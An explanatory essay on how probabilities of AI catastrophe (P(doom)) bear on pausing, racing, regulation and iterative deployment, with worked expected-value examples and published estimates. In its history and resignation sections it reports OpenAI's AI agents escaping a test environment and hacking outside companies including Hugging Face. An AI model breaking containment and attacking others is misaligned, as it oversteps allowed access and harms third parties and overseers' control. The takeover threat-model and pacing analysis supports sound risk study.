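# What a given probability of AI catastrophe implies for pausing, racing or iterative deployment

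## What do the probabilities and the policy options refer to?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. Researchers, executives and politicians quote such figures when they argue about how fast AI should advance, and people use the same figure to support opposite policies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. The radio station Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Hubinger, however, works for a company that builds some of the most capable models in the world. Low estimates do not reliably predict people's policy views either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030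 as fantasy, but he sees many other real risks and asked the US Senate in 2023 for safety reviews of AI models before wide release (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many of the high estimates rest on a fear of misaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hubinger, whose post TechSpot printed, considers the risk from current models low and worries about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Researchers call the acceleration that might follow "takeoff". It starts when AI automates AI research and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, and people disagree about whether it would last months or decades.

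### What people estimate when they state a P(doom)

A bare percentage leaves out the event, the period and the condition, and people fill those gaps differently.

Some people who give a probability of AI catastrophe mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *List of p(doom) values*, from the campaign group PauseAI, also counts a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI sets off. These outcomes differ in how many people survive and whether humanity can recover. A lasting loss of control, in which AI systems run the world and people cannot take power back, might leave almost everyone alive. Other disasters could kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild, which would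 make the loss appalling but not permanent. Catastrophe in the usual strict sense covers extinction and permanent losses on a comparable scale, so it excludes a pandemic from which humanity recovers.

The time period matters as much. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, pointed out that p(doom) can refer to death within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over a decade would add up to about 65% over a century, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Hardly anyone expects the risk to be constant, and most people who worry expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. But the arithmetic shows why estimates for this decade and this century should not be ranked together.

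A probability of catastrophe may also depend on conditions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). His statement contains two conditions and two events. Getting an overall P(doom) from it would also require estimates of how likely superintelligence is and how much alignment will improve before it is built.

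Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks extinction very likely, dislikes the single number partly for this reason. The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint and suggests at least separating the risk if someone soon builds superintelligence with present techniques from the overall risk. A person can think that superintelligence would be deadly if it came tomorrow and still give a modest overall figure, because she expects governments to step in or the technology to take fifty years. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure may be much too high, and others will then repeat it as a forecast. This is a fair warning about how people quote such numbers, but the distinction is still needed.

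An overall estimate of P(doom) also depends on which policies the forecaster expects. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues on its present course. A conditional risk is the probability if governments or companies adopt a particular policy, such as a pause. The overall estimate averages these risks, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each scenario is, so readers cannot recover the individual risks from it.

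Invented figures show how much can hang on definitions. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that anybody builds superintelligence this century. If it happens, she gives even odds that humanity loses control for good, and if humanity loses control, she gives one chance in five that everyone dies. For simplicity, she sees no other route to either outcome. Then:

- lasting loss of control this century: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%
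- extinction this century: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%
- lasting loss of control, given superintelligence: 50%

If she puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 20% and keeps the other odds the same, her figures for the coming decade are 10% for loss of control and 2% for extinction. If she also sees a 5% chance that people keep control but an AI-designed pandemic kills a large share of humanity, her P(doom) is 30% on PauseAI's broad reading. An interviewer could truthfully report her P(doom) as 2%, 5%, 25% or 50%. Two people could also both say "20%" while disagreeing about almost everything.

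### The range of published estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is at the top of the range. His latest figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026), is a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, because he argues that no AI system so far has been completely reliable. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives his estimate as 99%, and Axios gives it as 99.99%. The chance of survival is a hundred times higher in the first of these two estimates than in the second, which suggests that people hold numbers this high loosely.

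By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, told a reporter that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later in October 2026, at an event in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. He argued that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and dominate mankind (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

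Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize, usually says 10 to 20%. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* applies that figure to a period of three decades. (Three of the five experts The Conversation then asked said that AI poses no existential risk.) *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes Hinton in 2024 putting the risk above 50%. The two figures can be consistent, because the higher one was his own impression and the lower one took into account colleagues who worry less.

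| Person | Latest figure | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | extinction | a century | IBTimes UK |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | unspecified | none reported | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | three decades | The Conversation |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | a decade | TechSpot |
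| Yann LeCun | no number; not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | none reported | Forlini |

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% could come from the same outlook, since Amodei's event is much broader and Hubinger's period is short. The figures also don't come from a calculation that others could check. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess", and Yudkowsky says most people lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. It is safer to read the figures as rough statements of how worried each person is. The gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy then reflects a real difference in worry, though a gap between 10% and 20% may not. The people in the table are also unusually outspoken; in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%.

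### From the 2023 letter to the debate of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading company stopped. Two months later many prominent figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no policy. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The companies' positions shifted in 2026. Anthropic wrote in June that the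 world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI held that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By September, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views, general news outlets were covering P(doom).

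### The policy options

A pause is a halt to improving frontier capabilities. It can bind one company, one country or everyone, and it can end on a date or when some condition is met. The 2023 letter proposed a coordinated pause with a minimum length. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions rather than an end date, and it would leave developers free to improve AI short of superintelligence. OpenAI's pause after the July break-out was unilateral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to halt its own model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

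Anthropic rejects an immediate pause by one laboratory alone, arguing that it would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. For a slowdown to be credible, the company says, several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, must stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped (Quartz, 2026). Someone who favours a pause may therefore mean a few weeks at one firm or an open-ended halt across the world, and can consistently support either one while opposing the other.

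Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Altman has said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. One way to do this is to limit an input. For example, the blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a cap on the gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. Such a cap is crude because better algorithms can get more from the same hardware, but inspectors could observe a data centre more easily than a training method. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down, and a signatory need not think it is time to use them.

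Racing means developing as fast as possible with the aim of reaching advanced AI before a rival. The motive is rival risk, the harm expected if a less careful or hostile actor gets there first. Someone with a high P(doom) can still favor racing if she thinks catastrophe would be even more likely with the rival in the lead.

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems and correcting problems as they appear in use. The term doesn't specify a speed. A company could release a slightly better model every month or a much better one every two years, and it would learn different things from each release.

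Strict regulation without a halt makes developers meet binding requirements while development continues. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses a US bill that takes a largely similar approach. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan said that companies would have to do exactly what an outside verifier deems necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would bar state laws about the development of AI models for three years.

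These options overlap, and people combine them. A company can release models step by step, submit each one to mandatory tests and still support a coordinated pause if the tests go badly. When a regulator blocks a model until its developer fixes a fault, the developer is in something close to a conditional pause, even if the law doesn't call it one. Racing is compatible with iterative deployment and even with some regulation, but not with a unilateral pause at the frontier, unless the company that pauses has a large enough lead to give some of it up. Comparing two proposals requires knowing whom each binds, how much it slows capability development and what would end it.

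### Expected value

The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that option and adding up the products. In another invented case, a good future is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0. With a baseline risk of 10%, continuing on the present course has an expected value of 0.90 × 100 = 90. Suppose a pause cuts the risk to 6%, but lowers the worth of the good future to 97 because cures and other benefits arrive later. The pause then has an expected value of 0.94 × 97 ≈ 91.2, slightly better than continuing. If the same pause cuts the risk only to 9%, its expected value is 0.91 × 97 ≈ 88.3, which is worse than continuing. The baseline risk is 10% in both cases, so which option looks better depends on how much one believes a pause would reduce the risk.

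## Why can one probability support opposite policies?

Even a P(doom) with a clearly stated event and period isn't enough to choose a policy, because nobody can work out from it how much a pause would change the risk or what people would lose by pausing.

### Three people who all say 20%

Three imaginary people, Ana, Omar and Ruth, all put the baseline risk at 20%, for the same event over the same period. They are judging the same proposal, a two-year pause by the leading American companies. Ana thinks researchers would use the time well, so she puts the risk under the pause at 8%. Omar expects a careless rival to take the lead, so he puts it at 26%. Ruth thinks the companies would mostly waste the two years, so she puts it at 19%.

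As before, the figures are illustrative, with a good future worth 100 and a catastrophe worth 0. The pause lowers the value of the good future by 3%, to 97. For all three people, continuing has an expected value of 0.80 × 100 = 80.

| | Risk under the pause | Value of pausing | Highest cost at which pausing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 0.92 × 97 ≈ 89.2 | 13% |
| Omar | 26% | 0.74 × 97 ≈ 71.8 | none |
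| Ruth | 19% | 0.81 × 97 ≈ 78.6 | 1.2% |

Ana should favour the pause, even if it caused four times the loss. Omar should oppose it even if it caused no loss. Ruth should oppose it at the current loss, but would narrowly accept it if the loss were 1%, since 0.81 × 99 ≈ 80.2.

The last column follows from a general condition. If b is the baseline risk, p is the risk under the pause, and c is the fraction of the good future lost by pausing, then pausing is better when (1 − p)(1 − c) > 1 − b, or equivalently when c < (b − p)/(1 − p). Ana, Omar and Ruth agree about b and c and disagree only about p. Estimating p is hard, and the estimate depends on beliefs about researchers, rivals and governments that can't be inferred from a P(doom).

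A person who thinks catastrophe is more likely can have less reason to support a pause. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100, a pause would reduce that to 97, and catastrophe is worth 0. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 5% to 1% should support it, because pausing is worth 0.99 × 97 ≈ 96.0 and continuing is worth 95. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk only from 60% to 59% should oppose it, because pausing is worth 0.41 × 97 ≈ 39.8 and continuing is worth 40.

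Each value of p also applies to only one proposal. Omar's estimate is 26% because a rival keeps going, so if the pause also bound the rival, he might put the risk at 10% and side with Ana. *We're not ready*, a forum post about pausing AI, distinguishes between proposals in this way. It expresses hope for a moratorium, even one with weak enforcement at first and continued hardware production, because the ban would signal to other countries how serious the threat is. It treats separately a pause by executive order, which the next administration would probably overturn. The post states very low confidence about the whole matter.

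### What the level does settle

No policy can remove more risk than the baseline b, so a policy that gives up a fraction c of what is at stake can be worthwhile only if b exceeds c. The same limit applies if people bear the loss whether or not a catastrophe follows, in which case pausing is worthwhile when b − p > c. Someone who puts the baseline at 2% should reject a pause that gives up 5% of the good future, however well it works, unless it has benefits besides lowering the risk.

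This limit came up in a forum discussion about regulating AI. One participant guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Another replied that with a P(doom) not much above 10%, it was hard to see how any intervention could have a double-digit effect. The arithmetic is right, since the pause would have to remove nearly all the risk. But the same commenter thought a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only about 0.7 points. That was roughly the share of people who died each year before the pandemic, a crude measure of the harm to people now alive from delaying life-saving technology by a year. The commenter found it plausible that a pause could reduce the risk by that much, but was sceptical of people's explanations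 of how it would do so.

People who think catastrophe is likely on the present course can consistently oppose a pause, but only if they believe it would do little to reduce the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 80% and expects a pause to reduce the value of a good future by a tenth. If she still prefers the present course, she must believe that the risk under a pause would be about 78% or more. If she put the baseline risk at 5%, she could prefer the present course whatever she believed about the pause, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for losing a tenth of the value.

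Near-certainty of catastrophe under every policy makes the policies hard to rank. If someone puts the risk between 97% and 99% whatever is done, no choice changes it by more than two points. A fall from 99% to 97% would triple the chance of survival, but nobody can estimate conditional risks finely enough to tell which policy would achieve it. Someone else might think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone but that governments could stop anyone from building it. That person sees an enormous difference between policies and has good reason to campaign for a ban.

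*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a forum post about maximising expected utility, compares worrying about "fixed amounts of doom" to worrying about sunk costs. Risk that no available action can change is the same under every option, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A high probability of catastrophe can be used to argue for gambling or for caution. One argument is that very pessimistic people have nothing to lose and should gamble, because at a baseline of 90% a policy could lower the risk by up to 90 points and raise it by at most 10. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant drew the opposite lesson. A participant in the same discussion quoted him as saying that people who think everything is doomed "should try not to mess anything up". If they are right, humanity probably loses anyway. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case a drastic unilateral gamble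 could wreck a future that would have gone well. Another participant objected that the same reasoning would count against operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

Whether a pessimist should gamble depends on how much the gamble would help if her bleak view is right. In an invented example, she gives 90% to a bleak view of the world, in which the risk is 99%, and 10% to a hopeful one, in which it is 20%. The gamble would raise the risk in the hopeful world to 30%, which adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point to her overall risk. If it cuts the risk in the bleak world to 98.5%, it removes only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, so she should follow Garrabrant's advice and decline it. If it cuts that risk to 97%, it removes 1.8 points, so she should take the gamble. The advice suits pessimists who think almost nothing would help if their bleak view is right.

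### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The timing is some evidence against critics' frequent suspicion that such warnings are meant to inflate the companies' valuations, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

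Two of his colleagues agreed with him about the danger and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" in the same reply that gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Hubinger admitting that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

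As far as their posts show, they differ over the argument for staying in the race. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon as saying that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Marks gave a similar explanation of why companies carry on, citing commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second motive matches Omar's belief that the risk rises if the careful developers stop.

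Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He thought the companies had alternatives, because warning shots such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made agreements on pacing between American laboratories more viable. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories". The level of risk alone doesn't establish that there are none, but his demand is reasonable when the baseline risk is high, because continuing then makes sense only if every feasible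 alternative is nearly as dangerous or worse.

One of Coxon's objections doesn't depend on how large the risk is under any policy. He wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack". A person could accept everything Anthropic believes about its rivals and still think the company has no right to decide this for everyone else.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the two men as reaching opposite verdicts on the same reasoning: Coxon decided that it was not good enough to keep working under, and Hubinger decided that it was. This is the journalist's interpretation. In the post that the article quotes, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" and did not explain his decision to stay. (People with high estimates have several reasons for working at such companies, and fear of a worse rival is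 only one.)

Coxon and Amodei may also disagree less about public policy than the resignation suggests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions for restraint across the field because they did not think they could safely slow down on their own. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a call for a slowdown. Coxon welcomed it as "a substantial step" towards what he wanted, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Coxon's resignation was a decision about taking part in the race, so it is weak evidence that he disagrees with Amodei about what governments should do.

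Others who share the fear have made different choices. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agrees with Coxon that the companies are imposing an unprecedented risk, and thinks that competition pushes them all to underinvest in safety. If so, outside scrutiny could lower the risk even while development continues.

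Christiano starts from a fear that usually supports racing but ends up supporting a pause. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. He wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Otherwise, China could steal the system while it was rapidly improving, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Someone with the same estimate would lose this reason for a pause if they thought the secrets were already safe or that no delay could make them safe.

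Readers who had only the warning were understandably unsure how to respond. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post left the most essential question unanswered, which was what people should do about the danger. Coxon's thread did mention pacing agreements and a possible ban, but neither follows from the danger alone.

### Does a high enough number imply stopping?

Many people feel that the argument must fail at some probability. They might accept that 20% leaves room for debate, but not that 80% does. Colbourn (2023) made a general version of this inference in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, claiming that people who argue against stopping or pausing either expect advanced AI to take a long time or have a low P(doom).

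The replies included a counterexample from the account evhub, apparently Hubinger's (another commenter addressed its owner as Evan). The commenter put P(doom) at around 80% and took short timelines seriously, but called global stops and pauses "basically unworkable" and preferred responsible scaling policies with government enforcement. Under such a policy, a developer may build stronger models only if it meets safety conditions fixed in advance. If the leading company could not show that it understood its model well enough, it would have to stop, and rivals who caught up would have to stop at the same point. Hubinger's later "over 10%" need not mean he had become more hopeful, since the commenter had not specified an event or a period for the 80%.

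The comment described the choice as a matter of the "probability of success". Its writer would have campaigned for a six-month pause instead if that were more effective at reducing the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline risk is 80%. A global halt would cut it to 20%, but a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of succeeding, so the campaign lowers the expected risk by 0.05 × 60 = 3 percentage points. Enforced scaling rules would cut the risk only to 50%, but a campaign for them has a 30% chance of succeeding, which gives 0.30 × 30 = 9 points. Campaigning for the halt is better only if its chance of success exceeds 15%.

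Colbourn disputed the inputs. He thought that governments would agree to an unconditional pause if they properly appreciated the danger, and that there was little time left to act. The other commenter expected at least two more generations of models before scaling became seriously dangerous, and Colbourn replied that this was only a couple of years. The plan for scaling rules relied in part on companies first adopting voluntary commitments that governments could then make binding, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its own scaling policy in February 2026. That makes the voluntary route look weaker, but it doesn't make a global halt any easier to reach.

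For a high estimate to imply support for stopping, then, several other things must be true:

- The people making the choice can bring about the halt, or have a good enough chance of doing so.
- The risk after the halt is substantially lower, counting what rivals do and what happens when development resumes.
- The reduction is worth more than the benefits that the halt delays or prevents.
- No other available policy does better once its cost and chance of adoption are taken into account.

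A very high baseline supports the third premise much more than the others, because it can justify greater sacrifices. *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* itself argues separately for the second premise, on the grounds that safety research is far behind capabilities and needs time to catch up. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a critical forum post, identifies two of these premises in the usual argument for delay: the delay must meaningfully reduce the risk, and that reduction must outweigh the harm to people now alive who would wait longer for medical advances.

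The first premise is hard to meet for a worldwide halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that the world first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, and notes that the understanding needed to resume safely might take decades of research. It also argues that humanity should be able to stop in a coordinated way whether or not people now agree that it should stop. Building that ability is a separate policy from stopping, with its own drawbacks and effect on risk. Ruth, who thinks a two-year pause would be wasted, could support building it in case she later changes her mind. Omar could support it because it would bind the rival he fears.

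Some people reject comparing expected outcomes altogether. Colbourn asked whether subjecting the world to a 10–25% risk of extinction could ever be responsible. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Such reactions may rest on a moral rule that nobody may impose a risk of that size on people who have not agreed to it, whatever a competitor would do. Someone who accepts this rule can conclude from a high estimate that a company must not build the system, without estimating the risk under any other policy. But she must hold to the rule even if a more careless company then builds the system and the danger grows. A government choosing between a national pause, a treaty and binding safety rules would still have to ask which leaves its citizens safest.

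## How is the risk under each policy estimated?

To choose the safest policy, a government needs an estimate of the risk of catastrophe under each one. A person's P(doom) gives only the average of these conditional risks, weighted by how likely that person thinks each policy is. Suppose Ines and Karl agree that the risk is 40% if development continues as now and 10% under an international treaty. Ines thinks the treaty has an 80% chance of happening, so her P(doom) is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Karl gives it a 10% chance, so his is 37%. Their figures differ only because they disagree about how likely the treaty is.

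If Karl came to share Ines's optimism about diplomacy, his P(doom) would fall, and someone might cite the lower figure as a reason against the treaty. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrates this mistake with a large asteroid on course for Earth. If people were certain to divert it, the overall chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but calling off the attempt would bring the danger back.

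### Estimates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has published separate risks for several policies. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes ways for the US government to slow American companies. In a worked example, outside assessors expect a full-speed takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to last 1.5 years. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. If a regulator capped the risk that each company may run, they think the chance would fall to around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China.

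The group calculates that, with three frontier companies, the 40% figure allows an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each company. If the companies' risks were independent, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a much longer takeoff would need a lower monthly cap. The group calls even 1% "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The cap looks attractive only in comparison with the 75% figure. The group gives the 40% and 75% figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

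The risk cap is one of four options for pacing:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would, for example, have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies would spend at least 70%, say, on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results of that research.
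- **An age limit on AI that does AI research.** Companies could use a model for this work only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- **A risk cap.** Assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below a threshold.

The group suggests starting with the pause as a stopgap, then moving to either the minimum shares or the age limit, while working towards the risk cap. Only the risk cap requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For the minimum shares and the age limit, the group projected how much they would slow the growth of capabilities, which is easier to measure but only a proxy for danger. It thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best of the four policies, because a company could earn permission to continue by switching to safer but less efficient methods. A fixed share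 of computing power doesn't reward that switch, and it provides most of its extra time early in takeoff, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

The group worries that under the cap, companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and that a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. METR already assesses risk at several companies, but the report the group cites contains no numerical estimates, so assessors would have to start producing them before the law could use them. The group also fears that the cap would do too little to encourage long-run safety research. It thinks more time at lower capability levels might be better where companies guard their models poorly, because competitors would have less to steal or copy.

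A month earlier, the group had compared a wider set of policies in its scenario *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces the figures from a supplement by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. Lifland gave the chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI, so the risk in the table below is 100% minus that figure.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
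|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

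The risks are Lifland's medians over different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming the attempt begins in early 2029. The odds are the range across five authors. Weighting each plan's risk by the midpoint of its odds gives an average of about 61% over the five plans, but the risks under Plan A and Plan D differ by 47 percentage points.

The group's two publications give different risks for domestic regulation, 55% in the table and about 40% in the worked example. The figures are compatible because the 55% covers both good and bad implementations, while the 40% is for a risk cap that works. The 15-point gap is three-quarters as large as the gap in risk between domestic regulation and racing, so how well a government carries out a policy may matter almost as much as which policy it picks.

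The future can also go badly without an AI takeover. Lifland thinks sabotaging China would make takeover slightly less likely than domestic regulation would, yet he gives both plans the same 25% chance of a great future. A government that ranked policies by takeover risk alone would choose sabotage, which the authors think carries a high risk of war.

Lifland's table has no estimates for an indefinite halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, so it can't show whether a halt is safer than a verified slowdown.

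### Why pauses can look more dangerous than they are

"The risk if there is a pause" can mean either the risk in those possible worlds where a pause happens or the risk that would result if someone imposed a pause. These can differ greatly, because governments and companies are more likely to pause when they have seen something frightening. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because doctors send the sickest people there.

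An invented example with 2,000 equally likely worlds shows how large the difference can be. In half of them alignment is hard, and the risk is 50% without a pause and 30% with one. In the other half alignment is easy, and the risk is 5% either way. People notice the danger in most of the hard worlds, so pauses happen in 80% of the hard worlds but only 10% of the easy ones.

| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
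|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a pause | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Hard, without a pause | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Easy, with a pause | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Easy, without a pause | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Catastrophe follows in 245 of the 900 worlds with a pause, or about 27%, and in 145 of the 1,100 worlds without one, or about 13%. Pausing seems to double the risk, although it does no harm in any world in the example. Catastrophe would follow in 27.5% of all worlds if nobody paused and in 17.5% if everybody did, so imposing a pause everywhere removes ten percentage points of risk.

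Someone who knew all these numbers would put P(doom) at 19.5%, since 390 of the 2,000 worlds end in catastrophe. That figure is neither the risk of pausing nor the risk of continuing. If a forecasting site asked her for the probability of catastrophe given that the leading companies pause before 2030, she would correctly answer 27%, but that answer could badly mislead a government deciding whether to order a pause.

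Estimates of the risk from continuing and from pausing should use the same beliefs about the world, so that only the policy differs. Evidence that alignment is hard should raise both estimates. For example, a government that became 80% confident that alignment is hard would put the risk at 41% if it continued and 25% if it paused.

The bias can also run the other way if pauses happen mainly where governments are competent and cooperative, because such governments would have handled AI better in any case. Lifland's 28% for Plan A may have this bias. The United States and China would probably agree to a verified slowdown only if both were alarmed and able to work together, and some of the safety in that scenario could come from those conditions. The same treaty would probably achieve less between two less willing governments.

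### Proposals to replace P(doom)

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than for its probability. To answer, they have to name an action, which they could avoid by giving a percentage.

A commenter who shared his dislike of P(doom) thought this question had serious problems too. It doesn't specify whether the policy is a UN treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a plan that somehow reaches the leaders of the top twenty laboratories. Asking for one sufficient policy also draws attention to drastic measures, when several weaker ones might be enough together. The answer depends on a person's whole view of how AI will develop, so it reveals that view no better than a P(doom) does. The commenter acknowledged that the question might help build political coalitions.

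Another participant replied that a package of policies is also a policy, which largely answers the complaint about weaker measures. A third recalled an argument about free speech that made no progress until the two sides discussed particular mechanisms for social media and found that they agreed. This is only an anecdote, but it is easy to believe because people with different estimates of AI risk often support the same measures.

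One participant tried to answer Yudkowsky's question, believing that artificial general intelligence would soon lead to superintelligence and that nobody could align superintelligence robustly. If general intelligence required models far larger than today's, this participant thought the minimum policy would be a permanent global halt under a treaty between China and the United States. If a training run costing less than $50 million could produce it, perhaps no policy would be enough. The question therefore did draw out some of the reasoning, including that the policy needed depends on how large a training run general intelligence requires.

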